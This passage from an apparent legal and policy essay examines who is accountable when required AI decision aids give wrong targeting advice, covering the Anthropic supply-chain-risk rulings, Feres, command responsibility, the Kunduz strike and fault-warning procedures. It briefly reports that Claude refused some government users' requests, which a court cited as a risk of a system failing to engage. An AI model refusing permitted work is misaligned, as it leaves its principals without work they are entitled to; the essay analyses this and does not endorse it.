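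Two courts have reached opposite rulings under different statutes. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California found for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, and that Section 3252, the procurement law the government had used against it, concerns sabotage by an adversary. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model and had dropped its claim that the company had a backdoor into deployed systems. Lin accepted that the department may buy from whomever it likes.

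On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it, even without a bad motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department reasonably worried that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The evidence included Claude's refusals of some government users' requests, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that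 Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its contracts under the supply chain act, but Lin's injunction still blocks the other designation, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.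 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The appeals court's majority said that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. On that reasoning, a supplier can tell the Pentagon that its model is unreliable for some task and still sell it the model. But suppliers may not be reassured. At a meeting in February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and added that other vendors had never raised them. If the vendors who raise no concerns get the contracts, suppliers have a reason to stay silent, which is what the Supreme Court tried to prevent in *Boyle*.

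A contract could separate the supplier's duty to warn from decisions about permitted uses. The supplier would have to disclose every fault it knows of, every kind of task it has not tested and every kind of request its model will refuse. The department would decide which lawful uses to accept, and the supplier could decline the contract. This would not satisfy a company that thinks a use is wrong however well the model performs, but users would still get the information.

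### Why service members can rarely sue

Boyle's father sued the manufacturer rather than the Marine Corps because the Supreme Court had held in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that the government is not liable to service members for injuries that arise from their service. Lieutenant Rudolph Feres had died in a barracks fire, and his family blamed a heating system that they said the Army knew or should have known was unsafe. In a companion case, an Army surgeon had left a 30-inch towel in a soldier's abdomen.

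The court cited the special federal character of military service and the benefits that injured personnel and their families receive. Later decisions relied more on the need to preserve military discipline, since a trial might require officers to justify their orders to a civilian judge. Justice Clarence Thomas has repeatedly urged the court to reconsider the doctrine. In 2019 Congress created an administrative procedure for claims of military medical malpractice, but it did not change the rest of *Feres*.

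With narrow exceptions, a service member who gets hurt because the Pentagon concealed a fault cannot sue the Pentagon for damages. For example, a few appeals courts have allowed veterans of nuclear tests to sue over the government's failure to warn them after they left the service. An analyst who suffers from having approved the wrong target would have even less chance of winning damages, because her injury is harder to prove and arises from the work itself.

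British law leaves more room for such claims. In *Smith v. Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered claims over deaths in Iraq. Corporal Stephen Allbutt died in 2003 when another British tank fired on his by mistake. His widow and other claimants said the ministry should have provided better identification equipment and better training in recognising vehicles. Other families sued over soldiers killed by roadside bombs in Snatch Land Rovers, which were lightly armoured.

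The ministry relied on combat immunity, the rule that soldiers owe no duty of care in battle. The judges voted four to three to let the claims proceed towards trial. They held that the immunity was narrow and did not automatically cover decisions about equipment and training made far from the fighting. Lord Hope, in the majority, cautioned against imposing unrealistic duties on the ministry, and Lord Mance, dissenting, feared that the ruling would bring war into the courts. In 2017 the government settled with the Land Rover families and apologised, so no trial established what the ministry should have done. Since 2021, a statute has barred most such claims about overseas operations after six years.

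Telling analysts what a decision aid does not check is a matter of equipment and training, and someone could do it months before any battle. If a British soldier died because a headquarters had misread an aid with a fault the ministry knew about, *Smith* would help the family get past combat immunity, but they would still have to prove negligence.

### Safety-of-use messages

When the US Army finds a dangerous defect in a vehicle or weapon, it sends a safety-of-use message to the units that hold the item. For aircraft, the equivalent is a safety-of-flight message. The message identifies the affected models, describes the defect and orders units to, for example, stop using the item, inspect it by a certain date or keep below a certain speed. Units acknowledge the message and report when they have complied.

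The method would transfer to decision aids fairly easily. A version number would replace the list of serial numbers, and since users have to log in, the platform could show them the warning before they opened the queue. A warning such as "This version confuses greenhouses with vehicle sheds in snow" is useful even if nobody has measured how often the error happens.

Deciding when to warn users of a fault is harder for an AI model than for a vehicle. A cracked axle is plainly a defect, but every model makes some errors, and analysts who got a message about each one would soon click past them. One workable threshold would be a pattern of errors that users could avoid if they knew about it. Occasional errors without a pattern can be counted in the tool's general error rate.

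Nothing public describes such messages for Maven. Legislation that a House subcommittee released in May 2026 would be a step toward them. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to update its policies on AI used for "target development" or "weaponeering", among other tasks, and to cover notifications about systems with only conditional or temporary approval. Section 1512 would set a legal objective of deploying new AI models on department-wide platforms within 30 days of release, which would speed up the changes that make warnings obsolete.

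### What secrecy and contracts can hide

There is good reason to keep some faults secret from the public, but an analyst who uses the tool has a clearance and needs to know about them more than almost anyone. For example, an enemy who knew that a model misses launchers under a certain kind of netting would use that netting. Sometimes the test report has a higher classification than the tool, perhaps because it names a sensitive sensor. The office that holds the report could then write a version that leaves out the sensor and the exact miss rate, and tells users only when to be careful and what to do.

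Contracts can also restrict warnings about known faults. Vendors may treat test results as trade secrets. Since the 1980s, some commercial database licences have forbidden customers to publish performance comparisons without the vendor's permission. These terms are called "DeWitt clauses" after Professor David DeWitt, whose benchmark embarrassed Oracle. It is not public whether the licences for Maven contain anything similar. An agency negotiating a licence could insist on the right to tell every user about any known fault.

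A contract can also assign responsibility to a party that users would not expect. Palantir's position that it is not responsible for the data in its system may be correct under its contract, but few analysts have read that contract. The Pentagon puts responsibility on personnel. In the CNN story *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas quotes an official who said that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". It is hard to defend that position while withholding known faults from the operator.

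### Reporting upwards

Users also have a duty to warn, because they see errors that testers missed. The obvious channel is the chain of command, which works well when a superior wants to hear about problems, but less well when he has promised his own superior to clear the backlog. Pentagon rules also require personnel to report possible violations of the law of war, but a wrong label that an analyst catches before anyone acts on it is not a violation. Such near misses can reveal a fault before it does harm, but they can easily go unreported.

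A report can also end up where nobody who needs it will look, as happened to the analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school.

Section 1034 of Title 10, the military whistleblower statute, protects service members who report a problem. No one may stop them from communicating lawfully with Congress or an inspector general. Superiors may not punish them, or threaten to, for telling those bodies or their chain of command about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or regulation, gross mismanagement, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

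Concrete reports fit the wording better. "Maven is often wrong" might be only an opinion about software, but "We forward nominations without the image check that our procedures require" describes a breach of regulations, if the procedures count as regulations. An analyst would do better to rely on the breach, because "public" safety may not include people in a foreign town.

The protection has limits. A service member who suffers reprisals complains to an inspector general, normally within a year, and the service's civilian head decides on a remedy. Courts have held that the statute gives no right to sue. The statute also does not protect someone who takes classified information to a journalist. An analyst may also struggle to prove that a poor evaluation was a reprisal if her commander can point to the 15 entries she left unfinished.

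### The proposed AI incident programme

Section 1501 of the same House text would come closer to what users need. It would require the defence secretary to set up a central programme to collect, analyse and act on reports of AI incidents. Incidents would include a system causing unintended harm, operating outside its legal or safety limits, or performing much worse than it should in realistic conditions. They would also include behaviour that could foreseeably have caused significant harm, so near misses would count.

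Service members, civilian employees and contractors' staff could all report in good faith through a protected process. A designated official would sort the reports by whether they need a response from one unit, one programme or the whole Defense Department. If a report needed a department-wide response, the department could keep using the system only after someone had confirmed that the fixes were in place. Congress would receive an unclassified report each year through 2031, and the department could add a classified annex.

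This design is strong on paper, but some of the drafting is loose. The official would issue alerts only "as appropriate", so users would have no right to a warning. The text bars retaliation "on the basis of that report alone", so a commander could cite a second reason for retaliating. It is also unclear whether an out-of-date database counts as a fault in an AI system, though the draft's mention of weaknesses in a "related component" might cover a data feed.

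Civil aviation gives people who report mistakes a stronger guarantee of protection. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. If they report within ten days, the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations. The Pentagon's programme would keep reports inside the department, so some analysts might not trust it.

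The programme is still a proposal. The House has passed its version of the defence act, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Negotiators were still working on a compromise text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The subcommittee's draft does not guarantee that Section 1501 will be in the compromise.

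### An adequate warning

Most users of AI have seen some form of this sentence:

> AI-generated results may contain errors. Verify important information.

A general warning that the system can make mistakes applies to every result, so it gives an analyst no reason to treat one result differently from another. It also makes her responsible for any mistake without helping her find one. A warning to someone at work has to be narrower than the information that valid consent requires. It should state the fault, the conditions in which the fault appears, the action to take and when the warning expires.

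Take the barracks in the target database that may have become a clinic. The fault is that the software does not check whether the entry is still right. The fault is most dangerous when nobody has confirmed the entry for a long time and there is some sign of civilian use, such as a new wall between the building and the base or a listing on a public map. The analyst should get a recent image and consult a source outside the target database. The warning can lapse once she has done both, but only for a time, because the building may change again. On her screen it might read:

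> Military use of this building was last confirmed in March 2023. This system does not check whether that has changed. A 2025 image shows a new wall between the building and the base, and a public map lists a clinic here. Do not forward this target until you have checked an image less than 30 days old and one source outside the target database. If you cannot, choose HOLD. Recording both checks clears this flag for 90 days.

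If a developer flagged every old entry, with or without signs of civilian use, reviewers could spend most of their time checking buildings that haven't changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 of a day's 1,000 nominations have gone unconfirmed for more than a year, and that 8 of those buildings have changed use. If each check takes half an hour, 400 flags would take 200 of the 240 hours that twenty reviewers have in a 12-hour shift, and only one flag in fifty would reveal a real change. If the software also requires a sign of civilian use, it might raise 60 flags and catch 6 of the 8 buildings. Those checks would take 30 hours, and one flag in ten would reveal a real change.

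People ignore warnings that seldom matter. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 percent of the drug-safety alerts on their computers. Some of those overrides were probably right, since many alerts were trivial, but a habit of dismissing alerts makes the important ones easier to miss.

If CNN's sources are right, commanders had warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike and went ahead anyway. The flag should therefore also stay attached when the nomination reaches the commander, and anyone who overrides it should have to enter a name and a reason, which a commander under attack could do in seconds.

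The remaining two buildings in the example changed use without any visible sign. The software would not flag them, and an analyst could easily conclude from this that they were safe to forward. Every entry, flagged or not, should therefore show the date a person last confirmed the building's use.

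## Who is answerable when a required tool gives wrong advice?

An analyst who has read that the software does not check whether a building is still a barracks cannot claim that she relied on it in ignorance. A commander who overrides the flag cannot claim ignorance either. Responsibility for most mistaken strikes will be less clear, because several people will each have done something slightly wrong without meaning any harm.

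People can be held accountable for a mistaken strike in three ways. A court can convict them of a crime. A superior, who needs much less proof, can reprimand them, remove them from a post or end their careers. Senior officials may also have to explain themselves to a legislature or lose office. Command responsibility, the doctrine lawyers mention first, concerns only criminal liability and fits software errors badly.

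### Command responsibility

Command responsibility makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. The older of the two main treaty versions is *Article 86* (1977) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). It holds superiors responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information from which they should have concluded that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures within their power to stop or punish it. The ICRC summarises Article 87 as requiring superiors to prevent grave breaches by their subordinates, suppress them where necessary and report them to the authorities.

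The newer version is Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. The text in Public.Law's *Responsibility of commanders and other superiors* makes a military commander criminally responsible if

- forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime that the court can try,
- the crime resulted from a failure to control them properly,
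- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to, and
- the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it or to refer it for investigation.

Other superiors, such as civilian officials, are harder to convict because the prosecution must prove that they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them.

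The two treaties also differ on how much a commander has to find out. In a 2009 submission to the court, Amnesty International argued that customary law, like the Protocol, makes superiors responsible when they have information that puts them on notice of crimes, but does not require them to seek it out. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard appears to require more. A commander whose staff never send him bad news is therefore probably at less legal risk under the Protocol than under the Rome Statute.

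The United States is party to neither treaty. It recognises command responsibility as customary law, but the Uniform Code of Military Justice has no article on it. Captain Ernest Medina, the company commander at My Lai, was tried in 1971 for his soldiers' killings. The judge told the panel that it could convict Medina only if he actually knew of the killings, and the panel acquitted him.

All these versions require an underlying crime. If the analyst forwards a clinic as a target because the software labelled it a barracks, and the commander approves it for the same reason, neither has committed the Rome Statute crime of intentionally attacking a civilian building. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, reaches the same conclusion about errors caused by old data. If nobody in the chain knew the building was a school, the most direct route to a war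 crimes prosecution is closed. The analyst has then committed no crime for which her commander could answer, even if he ran his headquarters badly.

Just Security also doubts that command responsibility applies at Minab, but it uses the test for civilian superiors on military commanders and so understates their possible liability. The absence of a crime by subordinates is a better reason for doubt. A Yugoslavia tribunal ruling, quoted by Case Matrix Network, an organisation that collects war crimes law, supports this. The tribunal held that superior responsibility is not strict liability, and that a superior must at least have had information that alerted him to a risk of crimes. A commander who is told that the software mislabels one building in fifty has been alerted to a risk of mistakes, not of crimes.

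The tribunal required a lower level of intent than the Rome Statute does. It read the word "wilfully" in the Protocol's list of grave breaches to include recklessness, so a person who knowingly took an unjustified risk of hitting civilians could be guilty without wanting to hit them. That difference may help explain why the United Nations mission on Iran suspected a war crime at Minab where Just Security saw none. An American prosecutor would have to use the federal War Crimes Act, which covers murder and intentional injury and excludes collateral damage.

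Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to close the accountability gap by treating software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would answer for a system under their control much as they answer for troops, and developers, procurement officers and operators would also count as commanders. Scharf and Bazzy also propose accessory liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. They reject strict liability, which would allow convictions without fault, and think judges could make both changes without a new treaty.

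The idea of a digital subordinate is hard to accept because soldiers commit crimes with a guilty mind and software has none, so a court would have to decide which of its errors to treat as crimes. A procurement officer who signed a contract two years ago also has no effective control over a system he cannot switch off. Accessory liability has a better foundation because it depends on what a person knew. It might reach an officer who passed on names from a list in which he knew one name in ten was wrong. But every attack carries some risk of an unlawful outcome, so courts would have to decide how much added risk is too much.

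### Verifying the target

Direct responsibility rests on the attacker's duty to verify targets under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, and does not depend on anyone else's crime. The duty requires feasible precautions, meaning steps that are practicable in the circumstances, considering both military needs and the danger to civilians. The American *Law of War Manual* contains a similar duty, and since its 2023 revision it has addressed people who "plan, authorize or make other decisions in conducting attacks". An analyst who accepts a target nomination could well be one of them.

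Captain Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer and law student, quotes the manual's examples of such precautions in *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point. Attackers can review how reliable their information is, check locations against no-strike lists, gather more information and confirm during the attack that they have the right target. They can also recheck previously approved targets at reasonable intervals, which might have taken the Minab school off the target list.

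Courts judge attackers by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. Lawyers often trace this test to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian region of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him through it, which they did not do. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because it found that the danger as it appeared to him could have justified the decision, even if he was mistaken.

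The test protects honest mistakes but not careless ones. Under the American wording, as the British military lawyer William Boothby explains in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a commander must honestly believe that the target is military, and must also use professional judgment and act reasonably. The commander must presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information, not speculation, indicates otherwise. The manual sets no fixed standard of proof. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, likewise argue against a single threshold for how certain an attacker must be. An attack on a launcher about to fire can be justified on weaker evidence than an attack on a warehouse that has been on file for a month.

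The word "available" is hard to apply to someone who works with only one system. Boothby regrets that the manual does not say "reasonably available", because he thinks the law requires attackers to consider all relevant information they could reasonably get. Suppose a public map shows a clinic that the decision aid omits. Boothby's reading would require the analyst to consider the map if she had a practical way to look at it. A narrower reading would protect her from blame, along with the headquarters that gave her access to only one system.

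### When reliance on a tool is unreasonable

Commanders have long relied on radar, informants and other people's reports without checking everything themselves. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, and by extension on any AI that had processed it.

Responsibility is easiest to assign when the tool has a known fault. If a message has told users that one version of the software misreads dates, a reasonable officer stops trusting that version's dates but may still trust its map coordinates.

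Failing to learn what a tool does can also be unreasonable. Ezekannagha argues that commanders cannot assess information in good faith unless they become familiar with the systems that supply it. Better information also raises the standard they must meet, because checks that were once impracticable become feasible. She leaves open whether an officer who fails to use such a system might also fall short. Her subject is counterfire, artillery fire aimed at the enemy's artillery, where a delay of minutes can let the target escape. She says the law tolerates fewer precautions there and expects more when planners have time.

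Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that chooses a fast AI-enabled method cannot then use the resulting lack of time to excuse missing precautions. This seems right for planned strikes on buildings. The group also claims that a force cannot comply with the law if it fields a system whose behaviour it does not sufficiently understand. Whether that is right depends heavily on how much understanding is sufficient, and armed forces will say that they have never fully understood their human sources either. Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states settle such questions.

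Automation bias raises a related problem, since the fault is in people's habits and armed forces already know about it. The *Law of War Manual* treats training and other measures against cognitive bias as precautions that the law does not require. Boothby disagrees. He thinks a force that knows bias leads to misidentified targets, and knows that certain measures reduce it, must take those measures as part of its duty to take feasible precautions. On that view, a headquarters that orders everyone to use a decision aid but does nothing about automation bias is at fault even if each analyst follows the procedure.

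### One strike, four versions

A hypothetical strike shows how these rules divide responsibility. A headquarters orders its analysts to process target nominations in a decision aid, which shows when somebody last confirmed each building's use. For some entries, the date shown is actually the day the software copied the record from an older database. A building that changed from a barracks to a clinic three years ago is therefore still listed as a barracks, confirmed last month. The analyst forwards the nomination, the commander approves it, and a missile kills 14 patients and staff. Nobody was under attack, and the strike could have waited a week.

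The table gives the likely results under American law.

| Who knew or did what | Criminal | Administrative | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew of the fault | Probably nobody | Perhaps the officials who tested and approved the software | The defence secretary, for the decision to require it |
| Only headquarters knew | The officer who held back the warning, for dereliction of duty | That officer, and whoever ran the reporting system | Senior leaders, if warnings often stalled |
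| The analyst knew | The analyst, for dereliction, if she had the time and means to check | The analyst, and whoever set her workload | Probably nobody, unless many analysts were in her position |
| The commander removed the verification step | The commander, for dereliction and possibly more | The commander, and any superior who agreed | The leaders who demanded the pace |

If nobody knew of the fault, the analyst and the commander have a good defence, because they saw a recent date, found nothing on the no-strike list and had no reason to doubt the software. Whether the United States broke the law is harder to say. Just Security describes the rule against attacking civilian objects as objective, so that the strike violates it on its face, but adds that the United States accepts a reasonable belief held in good faith. The testers may still be answerable if the fault was unknown only because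 none of them compared the displayed dates with the original records, since the Belgrade bombing had already shown that an old database entry can lead to a strike on the wrong target.

If another unit had reported the false dates three weeks earlier and a staff officer had left the report unread or unsent, the analyst and the commander would still have their defence, since nobody gave them the information. To convict the staff officer of dereliction, a prosecutor would need a regulation, procedure or custom that required him to pass such reports on. Without one, whoever should have written the procedure is more to blame. Just Security considers dereliction the realistic charge after a strike like Minab because it does not require intent to hit civilians. But prosecutors must tie the failure to a particular person, and the charge applies to people in uniform. A civilian official who failed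 to act on the same report would probably lose his job at worst. Claims against the supplier, if it knew about the false dates, face their own obstacles.

The analyst's position is worse if she had read about the false dates and forwarded the entry anyway. A war crime is still unlikely, because knowing that the dates are unreliable is different from knowing that this building is a clinic. Her liability for dereliction depends on what she could have done. She has little excuse if she could have opened the original record in two clicks, but a fair one if it was in a system she could not open and she had twelve minutes. If she had told the commander about the dates, he would have known about the problem too, and the decision would have been his. An order to forward the entry would then protect her unless the strike was plainly unlawful.

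In the last version, analysts compared every nomination with a recent image until the commander ended the check to reach 500 targets a day. The false date matters less here, because a recent image would have shown ambulances in the yard and exposed the error anyway. The commander cannot easily plead lack of time, because he chose the pace. He could argue that the software was more accurate than the check he dropped, which would be a serious defence if he had figures to support it.

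His own figures could also incriminate him. Suppose he knew that the image check had rejected 2 percent of nominations, so that about ten of every 500 unchecked targets would have failed it. Under the Rome Statute, a person can intend a consequence if he is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, and a prosecutor could argue that he knew he would attack some civilian buildings every day. The defence would reply that the crime concerns a particular attack, and that he believed each target was 98 percent likely to be lawful. No international court appears to have decided a case like this. A dereliction charge avoids the problem, since the prosecutor has to show only that he neglected a duty to verify.

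### Moving responsibility upwards

In all four versions, a superior ordered the analyst to use the software, so it may seem that the superior should answer for the software's mistakes.

The philosopher Thomas Simpson gives a careful argument of this kind in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*. He starts from a 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where expert commentators thought no good player would. AlphaGo estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that a human would have chosen the move, and later commentators credited the move with winning the game.

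Simpson expects military software to recommend plans that look odd but are sometimes good. A commander cannot judge such a plan by ordinary military standards, because it goes against them. She can only ask how reliable the software is in general, and establishing that is the job of the people who tested, bought and approved it. Simpson concludes that a commander who follows their guidance on when to use the software deserves neither blame if the plan fails nor praise if it succeeds. The responsibility moves to the institutions that authorise and regulate the software.

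Simpson applies the same reasoning to speed. He imagines an operator who must hold down a button while a defensive system engages 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds. She is formally in control, but he thinks it would be exploitative to hold her liable for the system's mistakes. In his account, responsibility also need not mean blame. A malfunction might kill an innocent person without anyone deserving blame, if the system put civilians at less risk than fighting without it would have and the risk was as low as technology allowed.

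Simpson's argument is much stronger for plans than for targets. A commander can test an unorthodox plan only by carrying it out, but she can find out whether a building is a clinic by getting a new photograph. Someone who could have checked the particular fact does not need to rely on the software's general reliability. The argument therefore protects the analyst in the first two versions of the invented strike, but in the third it protects her only if she had no practical way to check.

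The Pentagon says that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. This is easier to reconcile with Simpson than it first appears, because the chain of command runs up to the defence secretary and the president and so includes the people who require personnel to use these tools. The chain of command leaves out most of the officials who buy and test the tools. Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* would include them, because it describes human control as spread over a system's whole life, from the choice to invest in it to the review after its use. Boothby provisionally thinks that people who procure and test high-speed automated systems will also owe the duty of good faith, and the same reasoning would extend naturally to decision aids.

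In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler defends the traditional view that commanders remain responsible for work they delegate, and he extends it to software. Under US Navy regulations, a captain who is asleep when her ship negligently collides with another is still responsible, because command includes building a crew that can act properly without her. Filler thinks any accountability gap comes from institutional choices. He accepts that when people cannot react in time, responsibility shifts to those who set the limits and authorised the system. He and Simpson mainly disagree about whether the commander in the field is then excused.

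Two people can be fully responsible for the same mistake, so responsibility need not shift from one to the other. The official who orders analysts to use a decision aid should answer for choosing it, for any known faults the analysts weren't told about, and for how much time they were given. The analyst should answer for the checks that she had the time, access and authority to make. If she fails to make them, the official is still just as responsible, and a bad order does not excuse her from examining the picture in front of her.

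Allied operations make it harder to say who gave the order. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, imagines an Australian commander with ninety seconds to authorise a strike that a partner's model has recommended. The partner's intelligence staff built the evidence, and his own legal officer has thirty seconds to advise him. He asks whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own. Australian law still binds him, according to the article, but no published Australian doctrine explains how it applies to such a recommendation. The officials who could have settled this are in Canberra and the allied capital, and he will not be able to reach them by radio.

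### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the passengers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish adapted the term to automated systems. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for a failure despite having had only limited control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. The pilots received much of the public blame, but Elish pointed out that automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and that they had to take over suddenly with confusing information. An analyst who clears forty nominations a night is in a comparable position. The log shows that she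 clicked "accept", but it may not show who set the deadline or decided that she did not need access to the original records.

The first reply to Elish is that operators can be at fault even when they work in bad conditions. The pilots stalled the aircraft, and other crews had coped with similar sensor failures. If investigators excused everyone who worked with a poorly designed system, users would have less reason to check its output. Elish's idea is a reason to look beyond the operator, but it does not show that the operator did nothing wrong.

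Another reply, from Filler, is that software can record which information a person saw and which options they rejected, which gives investigators better evidence than they have about most human decisions. But he insists that such a record is not accountability, which requires someone to answer for what it shows. He also warns that senior leaders may claim they knew or controlled too little to be responsible, leaving their subordinates with the blame. The record would counter this only if it also covered senior leaders' decisions, including who shortened the review and who received each fault report.

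### After the Kunduz hospital strike

The discipline that followed a mistaken American attack in Afghanistan gives some idea of who is blamed in practice. On 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour at a trauma hospital in Kunduz run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 42 people. The crew had meant to hit a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized.

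The American military's redacted investigation, published in April 2016, found that the crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or the no-strike list, and that a data link had failed. After the aircraft moved to avoid a possible missile, its targeting system pointed to an empty field, so the crew looked for a building that fitted a verbal description and chose the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew trusted the description instead. Headquarters staff received the coordinates before the gunship fired and did not notice that they matched a hospital on the no-strike list.

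Sixteen people were disciplined, including a general. One officer was suspended from command and sent home from Afghanistan. The others received reprimands, formal counselling or retraining, and nobody faced a court-martial. The investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but concluded that no war crime had occurred because the crew had not known it was attacking a hospital. MSF thought the punishments were far too light.

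MSF also wanted an independent inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body created under Additional Protocol I. The commission offered its services, but it can act only if the parties agree, and it publishes its results only with their consent. According to the ICRC's casebook, states have never mandated it to conduct an inquiry.

Other cases suggest that the discipline after Kunduz was fairly strict by American standards. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. The Pentagon punished nobody after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, a mistake that Scharf and Bazzy attribute to overreliance on data. A few cases cannot establish a rule, but an analyst who approved the wrong building in good faith would probably be more likely to damage her career than to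 go to prison.

The discipline after Kunduz reached beyond the aircrew, so it does not fit the crumple-zone pattern neatly. However, only military personnel were disciplined, and no senior civilian official lost a job. A required decision aid involves more people whom such an inquiry might never examine, including the officials who approved the software and those who made it mandatory.

### State responsibility and compensation

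A state can be responsible for a violation even when no individual is guilty. The United States has joined the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which makes a country responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation, where the case demands it, if it breaks the convention's rules. According to the ICRC, this responsibility in some cases also covers private military and security companies that a state hires, and a state cannot excuse violations by pleading necessity or self-defence, except where a particular rule allows for necessity.

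The families of the dead have no easy way to collect compensation. The claim normally belongs to their government, and American courts have been unreceptive to foreigners' claims over combat. The Pentagon instead makes voluntary payments without admitting liability. After Kunduz it paid about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured.

Governments can obtain more compensation. The United States paid $4.5 million to the families of those killed and injured in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and $28 million for the building. In 1996, almost eight years after the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed. The payment was part of a settlement of Iran's case at the International Court of Justice, and the United States still did not accept legal liability.

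## What procedures and training can improve oversight?

Punishment and compensation come after a mistaken strike. The rules meant to prevent one call for good judgment but mostly leave units to work out how to exercise it.

### What the rules demand

The best-known American rule is in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The 2023 text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover Maven. If a launcher's software points out possible targets to the crew and ranks them, those are functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, and the launcher must meet the directive's standards for testing and design. Oddly, an analyst's software can do the same two things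 without being covered.

Decision aids still come under the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official and later co-wrote the paper on the West Point experiment, told reporters at the time of the revision that those principles apply to any system that uses AI, according to Breaking Defense. The principles require, among other things, that people be able to switch off a misbehaving system, but they do not describe how to review a target nomination.

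The 2023 text may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a security memorandum that gave the Pentagon until early September to update the directive, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the department would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or left less room for human judgment (Gallego, 2026). Horowitz was less worried, because he trusts the armed forces to want weapons that work.

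A change to targeting doctrine could matter more to analysts. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting publication without releasing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, quotes a chapter on the future that expects a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If the analyst with forty nominations has time to examine only 25, the other 15 wait under present practice, but under monitoring they could go ahead unless she stopped them. According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same reporting, the publication also tells personnel to avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human control, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

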